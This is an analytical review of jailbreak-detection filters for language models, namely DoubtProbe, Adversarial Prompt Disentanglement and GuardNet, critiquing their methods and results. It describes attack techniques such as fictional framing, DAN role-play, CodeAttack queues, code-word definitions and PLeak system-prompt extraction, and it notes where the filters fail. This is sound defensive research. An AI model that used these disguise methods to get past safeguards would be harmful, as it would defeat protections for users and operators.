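The request is the task whose result the user wants. The wrapping is everything else in the prompt that affects how the model interprets that task or presents the answer. *CCFC* (2025) represents a jailbreak as C ∘ I, where I is a prohibited instruction and C is the context that the attacker builds around it. One can tell the two apart by imagining the prompt with a part removed and asking whether the user would still get the result they want.

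The best evidence that a fictional frame is cover for another request is detail that the fiction doesn't need. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a chemist who has poisoned her brother has dinner with a detective. The scene is the request, because nothing would be left to ask for without the fiction. It needs tension and a convincing lie, but not the dose. Now suppose a user asks the model to play a retired chemist who explains [forbidden request] in numbered steps, with quantities. The role-play is wrapping, since the steps would be just as useful without the chemist.

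The test depends on what would satisfy the user, and the text doesn't always show that. One prompt in *DoubtProbe* introduces a thriller writer whose character must illegally get rid of "highly sensitive materials", and asks for the process in detail. The prompt could come from a real novelist or from someone who has such materials to get rid of.

### DoubtProbe

A filter could try to extract the request directly, as SAID does when it condenses a message to its real goal, but the wrapping may mislead the filter too. DoubtProbe, from June 2026, looks for a side effect of the wrapping instead. Its designers expect that a disguised prompt will be hard to summarise without losing something. It works as follows:

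1. A language model in the role of Structurer turns the prompt Q into a structured summary S. The summary gives the type of task, the stated goal, a short preview of each block of text, code, data or constraints, and any procedure for assembling content, such as decoding or reordering. The instructions tell the model not to infer motives or judge safety.
2. A Reconstructor receives only S and writes a new version of the prompt, Q̂.
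3. A Comparator receives Q, S and Q̂ and checks whether Q̂ has lost content, constraints, assembly steps or detail. Its instructions tell it to ignore whether the request is harmful.
4. A semantic auditor judges whether Q asks for practical help with wrongdoing.
5. The software blocks the prompt if either the Comparator or the auditor returns "block".

In the structural check, the Reconstructor receives only the Structurer's summary of a prompt. If two different prompts produce the same summary, the Reconstructor has the same input for both and cannot restore what the Structurer dropped. The Comparator can detect the loss because it also has the original prompt.

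This does not establish that harmful prompts lose more than harmless ones. In the queue example, the Comparator's stated reason for blocking was that Q̂ described three blocks of code only in general terms. That reason did not mention the harmful goal, and a harmless program of the same length might lose its details in the same way. The tests on harmless prompts used 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 775 alarming-looking questions generated with the OR-Bench benchmark. They included no harmless counterpart to CodeAttack, so the false positive rate for programmers could be much higher than in these tests.

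DoubtProbe needs no access to the protected model's weights or hidden states, so an operator can use it with a rented model. The operator must be able to hold back the answer, because the protected model starts generating it while the filter is still running. The software then releases or discards the text when the filter finishes. Running both at once shortens the user's wait but uses some computation on blocked prompts.

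The main tests used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, both as the protected model and inside the filter. GPT-4o judged whether answers to attacks were harmful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the system had refused harmless prompts. The attack success rates below are averages over nine equally weighted sets of attacks, and the false positive rates are averages over the two sets of harmless prompts.

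| Defence | Attack success rate | False positive rate | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% | – |
| Self Reminder, optimised version | 9.7% | 1.1% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8% | 5.3% | 50% |
| SelfDefend, which asks a second model about intent | 8.7% | 3.5% | 7% |
| RAIN, which makes the model check and revise its answer | 8.3% | 1.1% | 24% |
| Goal Prioritization, which tells the model to put safety first | 6.0% | 5.4% | 18% |
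| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 1.9% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6% | 59.1% | 33% |
| SmoothLLM, which combines answers to altered copies of the prompt | 0.4% | 96.4% | 1,307% |

DoubtProbe has the best balance in this table. However, Llama Guard 3 (not shown) refused 83% of the ordinary AlpacaEval instructions, and SmoothLLM refused 95%. A product that refused this many ordinary requests would be useless, so it seems likely that the researchers set up these baselines incorrectly.

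The 5% delay also understates how much computation DoubtProbe needs. The figure measures waiting time, and it comes from five harmless and five harmful prompts, each run three times. DoubtProbe calls a 72-billion-parameter model four times for every prompt, in addition to the computation for the answer itself. An operator with many users would have to pay for those calls even if nobody noticed a delay.

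The developers also tested each branch alone and a version that puts the semantic rules into the Comparator. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a family of hand-written role-play jailbreaks.

| Version | DAN | PAIR | CodeAttack | Average of nine attack sets | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 0.1% |
| Structural check only | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
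| Semantic audit only | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Both in one Comparator | 32.1% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Full DoubtProbe | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 1.9% |

The structural check is strong on code and almost useless on DAN, where the prompt is fluent and easy to paraphrase. The semantic audit is better on DAN and PAIR but misses much of the code. It let through 34.6% of the attacks that use a queue or stack, whereas the full system let through 0.2%. (The undefended CodeAttack figure may be wrong. The five categories have 520 prompts each, and their separate rates average 24%, not 15.2%.)

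The DAN results do not fit the rule that either branch can block. On its own, the structural check lowered the attack success rate by only half a percentage point. Adding it to the semantic audit should lower the rate from 32.6% to about 32.1% at best, but the reported rate is 24.9%. A likely explanation is in the paper's appendix, where the semantic auditor receives Q̂ as well as Q and also blocks if Q̂ has softened a harmful goal. The main text describes an auditor that receives only Q. If the appendix is right, the reconstruction may help the auditor detect harm, rather than only providing a second, independent check. Differences between runs could also explain the gap.

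DAN prompts account for more than four-fifths of the full system's average. Some of these may contain no disguise for the system to miss. One of the paper's examples of failure is a plain question, with no wrapping, about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and whether it is harmful depends on the operator's policy. The thriller prompt is a more serious failure. The reconstruction was faithful, but the auditor judged the prompt borderline and passed it, and the model wrote a concrete procedure for illegal disposal.

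The developers repeated the main tests with Llama-3.1-70B in place of Qwen. Average attack success fell from 38.7% to 4.4%, but DoubtProbe refused 6.8% of the ordinary AlpacaEval instructions, compared with 2.3% of the alarming-looking questions. A filter that reacted mainly to alarming words would refuse more of the alarming-looking questions, so many of these errors probably came from the structural check.

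They also tested the complete system against three attacks that revise their prompts, using 100 harmful requests. LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates existing jailbreaks, succeeded on 4%, PAIR on 10%, and a version of AutoDAN that uses a genetic algorithm on 22%. The PAIR figure counts answers that scored at least 9 out of 10 for harm; none reached PAIR's usual threshold of 10.

### Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement

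DoubtProbe compares whole prompts without needing to identify which part is harmful. *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts* (Fang and Fang, 2026) instead proposes a filter, Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement (APD), that treats a prompt as an adversarial part p_a and a harmless part p_b and aims to make the two statistically independent.

Mutual information measures how far two things are from independent. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

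H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H(X, Y) is the joint entropy of X and Y, which in APD are p_a and p_b. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For example, we could label each of 100 prompts by whether it is a story and whether its request is harmful.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 40 | 10 |
| Plain question | 10 | 40 |

Half the prompts are stories and half the requests are harmful, so each property has an entropy of 1 bit. The joint entropy of the four cells (story or not, harmful or not) is 1.72 bits, so the mutual information is 2 − 1.72 = 0.28 bits. Learning that a prompt is a story raises the probability that its request is harmful from 50% to 80%. With 25 prompts in every cell, the mutual information would be zero, and knowing whether a prompt is a story would not help predict whether its request is harmful.

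Fang and Fang cannot calculate this quantity directly for text, so they use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An older language model, BERT, first converts each token to an embedding of 768 numbers. The autoencoder compresses the embeddings E into a list z of 128 numbers, and training maximises

average of log p(E | z) − β · KL( q(z | E) ‖ p(z) )

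The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q for z is from a fixed distribution p in which all 128 numbers are independent. The weight β is 0.5.

This objective encourages the 128 numbers to be independent of each other, but nothing in it refers to harm, so it doesn't put harmful content in some of them and harmless content in the rest. The derivation assumes that z is divided this way into two lists, z_a and z_b, and writes the KL term as the sum of their mutual information and a second quantity. Under the paper's assumption about p, the second quantity equals the whole KL term, so the equation holds only if the mutual information is already zero.

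The evidence for the separation is a scatter plot in which 50 adversarial and 50 harmless prompts form two clusters with little overlap. Because the plot compares whole prompts, it doesn't show that the autoencoder can separate the parts of one prompt.

#### The semantic graph

APD also represents the prompt as a graph. Each token or phrase is a node, and the weight of the edge between two nodes is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Fang and Fang expect malicious tokens to be closely connected to each other. If A is the table of edge weights and D is a table with each node's total weight on the diagonal, the graph Laplacian is

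L = D − A

Suppose a prompt contains the words "bread", "oven", "poison" and "dose". Let the edges bread–oven and poison–dose have weight 1, let oven–poison have weight 0.1, and leave the other pairs unconnected. Then L is

```
          bread   oven   poison   dose
bread       1      −1       0       0
oven       −1      1.1    −0.1      0
poison      0     −0.1     1.1     −1
dose        0       0      −1       1
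```

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some list of numbers f, not all zero, satisfies Lf = λf. The eigenvalues here are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. To see what they measure, give each node i a number fᵢ. Then

fᵀLf = Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all edges and wᵢⱼ is the edge's weight. This is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. It is zero when all the numbers are equal, which is why the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, λ₂, indicates how easily the graph falls into two groups, a connection that *Learning Spectral Representations of Code through Latent Graph Learning* (2026) credits to Miroslav Fiedler's work of 1973. Without the weak edge, λ₂ would be 0. If that edge had weight 1 like the others, λ₂ would be 0.586.

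The list of numbers that goes with λ₂ is called the Fiedler vector. Here it is proportional to (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1), and its signs separate the baking words from the poisoning words. But reversing every sign gives an equally valid vector, so the signs don't show which group is harmful. The split also doesn't show that either group is harmful, since a prompt about bread and football would split just as neatly.

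These spectral features, which are based on eigenvalues and eigenvectors, capture little of the structure that hides a request. Fang and Fang describe the graph as directed, but cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so an edge can't record that a question depends on an earlier definition. Reordering the nodes doesn't change the eigenvalues either, so word order affects them only through the embeddings. *GuardNet* (2025) also builds a graph from a prompt's tokens, but uses more than one kind of edge.

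The graph features may partly measure length. If all n tokens are connected and every edge has weight s, then λ₂ = n · s. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* reports that harmful requests average 18 tokens in plain wording and 142 in manipulated wording. With s = 0.5, prompts of those lengths would have λ₂ values of 9 and 71. Fang and Fang didn't compare APD with a classifier that uses length alone.

Research on hallucinations, or false statements by language models, gives a similar reason for caution. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) detected them using Laplacian eigenvalues, with graphs built from how much each token draws on earlier ones. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) pointed out that these eigenvalues are simply the numbers on the Laplacian's diagonal. A spectral feature can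 therefore turn out to be something much simpler, although this particular shortcut doesn't apply to APD because its graph is different.

#### The classifier and its results

A small four-layer transformer receives z and the graph features and classifies the prompt as adversarial or harmless. It learns from labelled examples with the same loss as a guard model. If the result is "adversarial", the software is supposed to remove or rephrase p_a and pass p_b to the protected model.

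Fang and Fang's two theoretical guarantees are of little use, though the measured results don't depend on them. The first is that the Cheeger constant h, the smallest ratio of cut edges to nodes on the smaller side of a split, is at most √(2λ₂). This fails for a graph of ten nodes with an edge of weight 1 between every pair, where h is 5 and √(2λ₂) is √20, or about 4.5. The usual version for this Laplacian also includes the largest total edge weight at any node. The second guarantee limits the classifier's error using its number of possible parameter settings. A transformer of this size has roughly 3 million parameters, and even if each could take only two values, 14,700 training examples would give an error limit of more than 800%.

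The table gives averages over three datasets for APD and its rivals, and the results of removing parts of APD.

| Filter | Detection accuracy | False positive rate | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 65.4% | 7.7% | 10.8 ms |
| Clustering of embeddings | 78.6% | 5.1% | 15.6 ms |
| Classifier on the model's output | 84.1% | 5.0% | 45.6 ms |
| Adversarially trained model | 86.7% | 6.0% | 38.2 ms |
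| APD | 92.3% | 3.7% | 12.3 ms |
| APD without the autoencoder | 82.7% | 6.0% | 12.1 ms |
| APD without graph features | 85.3% | 5.5% | 11.5 ms |

Fang and Fang also report that APD reduced harmful outputs by 87.4%, but they don't name the protected model. Detection accuracy was 89.7% on 1,000 new attacks involving role-play, code or several languages, but none of these attacks adapted to the filter.

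APD's scores are not comparable with DoubtProbe's. Both papers report results on a dataset called JailbreakBench, but APD's version has 5,000 prompts, while DoubtProbe's is built around 100 harmful requests. Nearly half of the prompts in APD's three datasets come from ToxicPrompts, which Fang and Fang attribute to a study of toxic language, and offensive words are much easier to detect than a calm request inside a story.

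Removing the autoencoder or the graph features clearly hurts performance, but the reason is uncertain. The classifier normally receives z, and the paper doesn't say what it received when there was no z. If it received only graph features, the drop of almost 10 points shows only that it needs some description of the text. A better test would give it the BERT embeddings without attempting separation. Removing only the Fiedler vector lowered accuracy to 89.4%, so that vector seems to help a little. The disentanglement in the title is the least tested part of the method, because Fang and Fang never compared p_a with labelled tokens and didn't test the repair step separately.

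### Prompts that do not split

The assumption that a prompt's parts are independent holds for some prompts. A user might ask for a translation of a bread recipe and then, in the same message, for [forbidden request]. The two tasks are unrelated, so a filter could delete the forbidden one and the user would still get a correct translation.

A convincing framing usually depends on the request it disguises. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt as a combination of a goal and a framing, and argues that a detector should not try to make the two fully independent. If they were, any goal would make a sensible prompt with any framing, but a confession to a priest is a natural framing for a request about a crime and an odd one for a request for a spreadsheet formula.

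Farzam and colleagues trained a network to extract separate representations of goal and framing from a model's hidden states, using pairs of prompts that shared one and differed in the other. The separation was partial. On Llama-3-8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing representation, and the goal explained 18%. Their detector, FrameShield, flags prompts whose framing is unlike that of harmless ones. On their own prompts, its accuracy with Llama-3-8B was 76% to 82%, depending on the layer, compared with 75% for an earlier detector called JBShield. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best version reached 94%, compared with 66% for JBShield. So a partial separation can be useful, but FrameShield needs access to hidden states and may well flag harmless requests with unusual framing, such as one asking a lawless narrator to explain how to bake bread.

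In other prompts, the harm is in neither part. Suppose a user defines two code words and then asks about one of them.

| | "How do I make apple?" | "How do I make pear?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Apple" means bread, "pear" means [a weapon] | Harmless | Harmful |
| "Apple" means [a weapon], "pear" means bread | Harmful | Harmless |

If all four prompts are equally common, the definitions and the question have zero mutual information, which is APD's goal. But knowing either part alone leaves the chance of harm at 50%, and only the two together determine whether the prompt is harmful. Independence between the parts therefore can't guarantee that one of them contains the harm.

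A filter could disarm the harmful versions by deleting the definitions or the question, but it isn't useful to call either one the "adversarial part", since the same words appear in the harmless versions. CodeAttack's queue is difficult to filter for the same reason, because the words and the function that joins them are both ordinary until the program runs. A classifier that judges the whole prompt can still catch such attacks, but it has to work out what the parts mean together.

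## GuardNet, a filter that combines all three

GuardNet turns a prompt into a graph of its tokens, so that a classifier can take account of how distant parts relate to each other. Javad Forough, Mohammad Maheri and Hamed Haddadi of Imperial College London describe it in *GuardNet*. One neural network judges whether the whole prompt is an attack, another marks the adversarial tokens, and both use a graph whose links partly follow the grammar. (Neves and colleagues gave the same name, *GuardNet*, to an unrelated filter that combines several shallow neural networks.)

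GuardNet receives only the user's message and needs no access to the protected model or its system prompt. Forough and colleagues define a jailbreak as a message that makes the protected model break a rule, either by revealing part of the system prompt or by producing forbidden content. Whether a message is a jailbreak therefore depends on the model and the system prompt. Because GuardNet has neither, it has to learn what attacks usually look like.

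### Building the graph

GuardNet first runs the prompt through Longformer, a 2020 language model for long texts. Longformer accepts up to 4,096 tokens and returns a hidden state for each one. It is frozen, meaning that GuardNet's training doesn't change it.

Longformer also returns its attention values, which determine how much each token's hidden state draws on every other token. GuardNet averages these values across Longformer's attention heads to get a table A, where Aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j.

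Every token becomes a node, with its hidden state as the starting value. The software then adds links from three sources:

- Word order links each token to its neighbours.
- Attention links each token to the k tokens with the highest values in its row of A.
- Grammar links the words that a dependency parser connects.

For a prompt of L tokens, the full set of links is

E = {(i, i+1), (i+1, i)} ∪ {(i, j) : j in the top k of row Aᵢ} ∪ {(i, j) : i and j share a dependency}

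where i in the first set runs from 1 to L − 1. The algorithm also drops any attention link that spans more than w tokens, but the published settings give no value for w.

The sentence "The nurse checked the dose" is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose each word is one token, k is 1, and the strongest attention runs from "The" to "nurse", "nurse" to "checked", "checked" to "dose", "the" to "dose" and "dose" to "nurse". These attention values are invented, but the grammar links come from the dependency tree shown earlier.

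| Pair | Word order | Grammar | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The – nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| nurse – checked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| checked – the | Yes | No | No |
| the – dose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| checked – dose | No | Yes | Yes |
| nurse – dose | No | No | Yes |

The graph links six of the ten possible pairs. A grammatical link joins the verb to its object, skipping the article between them, and an attention link joins "nurse" to "dose". Because E is a set, a link that comes from all three sources counts once, and E doesn't record which sources it came from.

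With the k = 32 used in the experiments, each token in a five-token sentence links to all four others. Tokens also all link to one another in any prompt of up to 32 tokens, unless w is very small. The parser then adds nothing, because every link it could supply already exists.

In longer prompts, attention supplies up to 32 links per token and the parser adds about two, some of which duplicate links from the other sources. Dependency links therefore make up at most about 6% of the total, and the networks can't distinguish them from the rest.

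### Graph attention

A graph attention layer updates each node by taking a weighted average over the nodes it links to. It is separate from the attention inside Longformer, which only helps to decide which links exist. If hᵢ is the current list of numbers at node i, a standard layer computes

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( aᵀ [Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ] )

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(eᵢₘ)

hᵢ′ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ

Here ‖ joins two lists end to end, LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers, and W and a are set during training. The score eᵢⱼ measures how relevant node j is to node i. The second line turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, where m runs over all the nodes that i links to. The last line uses these weights to take the average.

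In the example, "dose" links to "the", "checked" and "nurse". Suppose their scores are 0, 1.1 and 0.7. The exponentials are about 1, 3 and 2, so the weights are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If Whⱼ is a single number, and is 0 for "the", 6 for "checked" and 3 for "nurse", the new value for "dose" is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. Without the link to "checked", the weights would be 1/3 and 2/3 and the new value would be 2. (Most implementations also include the node itself in the average.)

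Each graph layer moves information along one link. If links joined only neighbouring words, "The" and "dose" would be four links apart, so two layers could not connect them. Extra links shorten the path. But Longformer's own attention already brings surrounding text into the initial hidden states, so information about distant tokens doesn't have to travel through the graph.

### Two networks and one rule

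The prompt network has two graph attention layers. The first has four heads, each with its own weights, and the second has one. The network averages the final values of all the tokens into one list of numbers, converts that into a probability that the prompt is adversarial, and flags the prompt if the probability exceeds a threshold. It trains on labelled prompts with the same loss as a guard model.

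The token network uses the same graph and hidden states. Its three layers have eight, four and one heads, and it returns a probability for each token instead of averaging over the tokens.

Most tokens in a typical training prompt are harmless, so a network could achieve a low average loss by marking almost nothing. Forough and colleagues use focal loss to prevent this. If N is the number of tokens, pᵢ is the estimated probability that token i is adversarial and yᵢ is its label, training minimises

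−(α/N) Σ (1 − pᵢ)^γ log pᵢ − ((1 − α)/N) Σ pᵢ^γ log(1 − pᵢ)

where the first sum covers tokens with yᵢ = 1 and the second those with yᵢ = 0. The weight α makes mistakes on adversarial tokens more expensive. The exponent γ, which is 2 in the experiments, reduces the loss on tokens that the network already classifies well. Under ordinary loss, an adversarial token with p = 0.1 costs 22 times as much as one with p = 0.9. With γ = 2, it costs about 1,770 times as much, so training concentrates on the tokens that the network gets wrong.

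The paper's text gives 0.95 as an example value of α, which weights adversarial tokens 19 times as heavily as harmless ones. The list of settings gives "[1, 50]", apparently a ratio of 50 to 1. Either ratio strongly favours recall over precision.

For each incoming prompt, the filter builds the graph and runs the prompt network. If the network does not flag the prompt, the filter passes it unchanged to the protected model. If the network flags it, the filter runs the token network, replaces every token that scores above a second threshold with a neutral placeholder, and sends the edited prompt to the protected model to answer.

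GuardNet is a cascade, so the token network cannot catch an attack that the prompt network misses. Its published algorithm repairs prompts instead of blocking them, but elsewhere the paper describes deleting the marked tokens and, in one place, rejecting the whole prompt.

### Attacks and labels

The tests used two attack generators, PLeak and LLM-Fuzzer. PLeak tries to extract the system prompt. It sets up a stand-in application with system prompts that the attacker knows, searches for messages that make the stand-in repeat them, and sends the best messages to the real application. LLM-Fuzzer tries to elicit forbidden content. It picks a jailbreak template, inserts a harmful question, alters some of the wording and keeps the result if it gets past the target's safety training.

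Forough and colleagues built two datasets by running PLeak on sentences from financial news and on single-sentence extracts from film reviews. They built a third with LLM-Fuzzer, starting from 77 hand-written templates and 100 unsafe questions. All the attacks targeted Llama-2-7B without GuardNet in place. The threat model grants attackers unlimited queries, so an attacker could test prompts against the filter and might find ones that pass, but the experiments don't cover this.

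They trained and tested with five-fold cross-validation: they split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They set aside some of the training data to choose the thresholds.

The token labels come from comparing each attack with the prompt it started from. A token that is the same in both gets a zero, and a token that differs gets a one. This takes little effort and no human judgement, but it labels every token the program changed as adversarial, whether or not the change helped the attack work. If LLM-Fuzzer replaced "a" with "the", for example, "the" would get a one.

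The result also depends on how the software lines up the two texts, which the paper doesn't specify. If "Review this film" becomes "Now review this film", a comparison that allows for insertions marks only "Now", while a comparison by position marks all four words because none matches the original word in the same position.

It isn't clear what the starting prompt was for LLM-Fuzzer. If it was the bare question, the labels mark [forbidden request] as harmless and the template around it as adversarial, so a perfect mask would leave a plain harmful request. If it was a template with the question already inserted, the labels also mark most of a hand-written jailbreak as harmless and only the program's alterations as adversarial, so a perfect mask might leave a working jailbreak.

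### Detection of whole prompts

For whole prompts, the only competing method was TextDefense, which Shen and colleagues designed to detect adversarial text in general. It measures how much each word affects the output of a frozen language model and flags a text if the distribution of these effects is unusual. The false alarm rates below are estimates from the published precision and recall, assuming that half the prompts are attacks, which fits the published accuracies.

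| Attacks | Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak, financial news | GuardNet | 90.3% | 100.0% | 94.8% | About 11% |
| | TextDefense | 59.9% | 90.5% | 72.1% | About 61% |
| PLeak, film reviews | GuardNet | 97.9% | 100.0% | 98.9% | About 2% |
| | TextDefense | 68.5% | 93.7% | 79.1% | About 43% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | GuardNet | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | About 0% |
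| | TextDefense | 50.1% | 98.3% | 66.4% | About 98% |

GuardNet missed almost no attacks. But on financial news it wrongly flagged about one in nine harmless sentences, despite an F1 of 94.8%. At that rate, precision would fall far below 90% in a service where attacks are rare.

TextDefense is too weak a baseline for the comparison to mean much. On LLM-Fuzzer, it flagged nearly every prompt and scored an F1 of 66.4%, which the paper's abstract compares with GuardNet's 99.8%. Flagging every prompt would score 66.7% when half of them are attacks.

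TextDefense's F1 scores on the PLeak data also differ between the text and the table. They are 67.2% for financial news and 67.4% for film reviews in the text, but 72.1% and 79.1% in the table. The table is probably right, since its F1 scores follow from its precision and recall figures. If so, GuardNet's lead is about 23 points on financial news instead of 28, and 20 on film reviews instead of 31.5.

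The harmless prompts matter more than the baseline. In the PLeak data, the harmless prompts are statements from news stories and reviews, while an attack has to get the model to reveal its instructions. A classifier might do well just by detecting that a prompt contains an instruction. Chat users give instructions all the time, so their prompts could cause many more false alarms than the news sentences did.

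The paper doesn't describe the harmless prompts in the LLM-Fuzzer data. If they were short questions, the network could identify most attacks by the length of their templates alone. The paper also doesn't mention keeping all variants of a template in the same fold. With only 77 templates, variants of the same one could easily appear in both the training and test data, and the network would then only need to recognise a familiar template.

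The published design includes no harmless requests in manipulated wording, such as the story about baking bread. The prompt network may therefore detect manipulation rather than malicious intent, although Forough and colleagues describe it as detecting "adversarial intent". Its score would be the same either way if every manipulated prompt in the test is an attack.

A later project page, also titled *GuardNet*, reports results on six benchmarks and compares the filter with stronger baselines. On JailbreakBench, GuardNet has a prompt-level F1 of 98.5%, compared with 93.3% for a retrained RoBERTa (a language model related to BERT) and 77.0% for Llama Guard. On LLM-Fuzzer, GuardNet's F1 is 90.0% and RoBERTa's is 79.2%. GuardNet's score there is almost 10 points below the earlier result, and the page doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is the more cautious one to use, and it still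 puts GuardNet ahead of the other filters.

### Marking the tokens

Dynamic Attention was the baseline for token masks. Forough and colleagues' version looks for tokens with unusual attention patterns and uses a small classifier to mark them. Shen and colleagues presented the method in 2024 as a way to make language models more robust, so locating adversarial tokens was not its main purpose.

| Attacks | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Area under the curve |
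|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak, financial news | GuardNet | 88.8% | 91.3% | 90.0% | 81.8% | 98.7% |
| | Dynamic Attention | 90.8% | 64.2% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 96.7% |
| PLeak, film reviews | GuardNet | 90.4% | 92.1% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 98.8% |
| | Dynamic Attention | 97.2% | 59.5% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | GuardNet | 63.5% | 90.8% | 74.7% | 59.6% | 83.0% |
| | Dynamic Attention | 37.6% | 66.4% | 48.0% | 31.6% | 68.0% |

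On film reviews, GuardNet leads Dynamic Attention by 17 points in F1 but only half a point in area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Dynamic Attention evidently ranked the tokens almost as well but marked too few of them. A lower threshold would have raised its recall and somewhat reduced its precision, and might have closed much of the F1 gap. On LLM-Fuzzer, GuardNet ranked the tokens much better, so the choice of threshold would not explain its lead.

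The drop from PLeak to LLM-Fuzzer is expected given the earlier discussion of fluent jailbreaks. PLeak adds text that has little to do with the news sentence or review around it, while LLM-Fuzzer changes words inside a long role-play, where an altered sentence may look just like the original.

The project page also lists a token-level F1 of 98.0% on JailbreakBench and 86.9% on Raccoon, a benchmark of attempts to extract system prompts. Two of the rivals on Raccoon, BERT and RoBERTa, both score exactly 68.86%. Two different models would rarely match to the second decimal place unless both were doing something very simple, such as marking every token as adversarial. That would give the same score if 52.5% of the tokens were adversarial, so these two models may not have learned to locate anything.

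### A new topic with the same attack

To test whether GuardNet works beyond its training data, Forough and colleagues trained it on one PLeak dataset and tested it on the other without adjusting the thresholds.

| Training data | Test data | Prompt F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | Financial news | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| Financial news | Film reviews | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Film reviews | Film reviews | 98.9% | 91.2% |
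| Film reviews | Financial news | 99.0% | 90.2% |

Changing the topic between training and testing did not harm detection. The networks trained on film reviews even detected attacks in financial news better than those trained on financial news. The prompt-level score depends mainly on the training data and hardly changes with the test data, which suggests that the news sentences are no harder to classify than the reviews. The networks trained on financial news may score lower because their threshold is badly placed, since their area under the curve on financial news is 99.8%.

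The attack program, the task and the system prompt were the same in both datasets, according to the paper. The results therefore show that GuardNet doesn't rely on financial or film vocabulary, but not how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack. Training on PLeak and testing on LLM-Fuzzer would have been a much harder test, but the paper includes no such experiment.

### Whether the graph helps

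Forough and colleagues credit the results to the combination of word order, grammar and attention in the graph. To support this, they would have to remove one kind of link at a time and retrain the networks. Neither the 2025 paper nor the project page includes such a test, so the contribution of syntax remains unmeasured.

The dependency links probably contribute little because, with k = 32, they duplicate attention links in short prompts and are rare in long ones. The PLeak data consist of single sentences with some added text, so in many of these prompts attention probably already links most of the tokens. The project page calls the graph "typed", which would help if the networks could tell which links came from the parser, but the formula on the page merges the three sets of links into one.

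The parser works on words, while Longformer works on pieces of words. The paper doesn't explain how the software connects the two. This matters most for gibberish and misspellings, which break into many pieces.

Even the benefit of the graph as a whole is uncertain. The natural baseline would be a classifier that averages Longformer's hidden states and judges the prompt without a graph. The project page's comparison with RoBERTa and BERT is closer to this baseline than the comparison with TextDefense is, but it also changes the language model. RoBERTa and BERT normally accept at most 512 tokens, so they may have processed only part of the longer LLM-Fuzzer prompts.

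*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) includes a component test of its own filter, AdvGuard. When AdvGuard judged each prompt by itself, it caught 69% of attacks, with an F1 of 74% to 81%. The full version adds conversation signals and a graph classifier. The graph stage kept recall at 100% and either reduced the false positive rate or left it unchanged. AdvGuard's graph connects related queries rather than the tokens of a single prompt, so its results can't replace the missing component test of GuardNet.

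The graph slows GuardNet down. On one Quadro RTX 5000 graphics card, each of GuardNet's two levels took about 52 milliseconds on financial news and 38 on film reviews. On the longer LLM-Fuzzer prompts, the prompt level took 789 milliseconds and the token level 727. TextDefense took 8 to 13 milliseconds and Dynamic Attention 21 to 39.

The two levels take nearly the same time although the token network has an extra layer, so Longformer and the graph, which they share, probably take up most of it. If so, screening a flagged LLM-Fuzzer prompt would take a little over 0.8 seconds, or 1.5 seconds if the two times have to be added. Either delay is noticeable in a chat, and harmless prompts of the same length would also have to wait for the prompt network.

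### How much text masking destroys

The published token scores allow a rough estimate of what happens to an LLM-Fuzzer prompt. Let a be the share of tokens that are adversarial, P the precision and R the recall. The share of tokens that the network classifies wrongly is

1 − accuracy = a · [ (1 − R) + R · (1/P − 1) ]

The first term in the brackets counts missed adversarial tokens, and the second counts harmless tokens that the network marks as adversarial. GuardNet's accuracy is 73.2%, its precision 63.5% and its recall 90.8%. These values give 0.268 = 0.614a, so a is about 44%.

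The same calculation for Dynamic Attention, with an accuracy of 68.6%, a precision of 37.6% and a recall of 66.4%, implies that only 22% of tokens are adversarial. Both methods should have been tested on the same tokens, so the figures are inconsistent. Averaging over five folds could explain a small difference but hardly a factor of two. If 44% of tokens were adversarial, marking tokens at random would have a precision of 44%, and Dynamic Attention would be worse than chance, which doesn't fit its area under the curve of 68%. The mismatch also occurs on the PLeak data, where GuardNet's scores imply that 23% and 28% of tokens are adversarial and Dynamic Attention's imply 14% and 16%.

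The table applies GuardNet's precision and recall to 100 tokens under both assumptions.

| Tokens | If 44% are adversarial | If 22% are adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and masked | 40 | 20 |
| Adversarial but left in place | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless but masked | 23 | 11 |
| Harmless and left in place | 33 | 67 |

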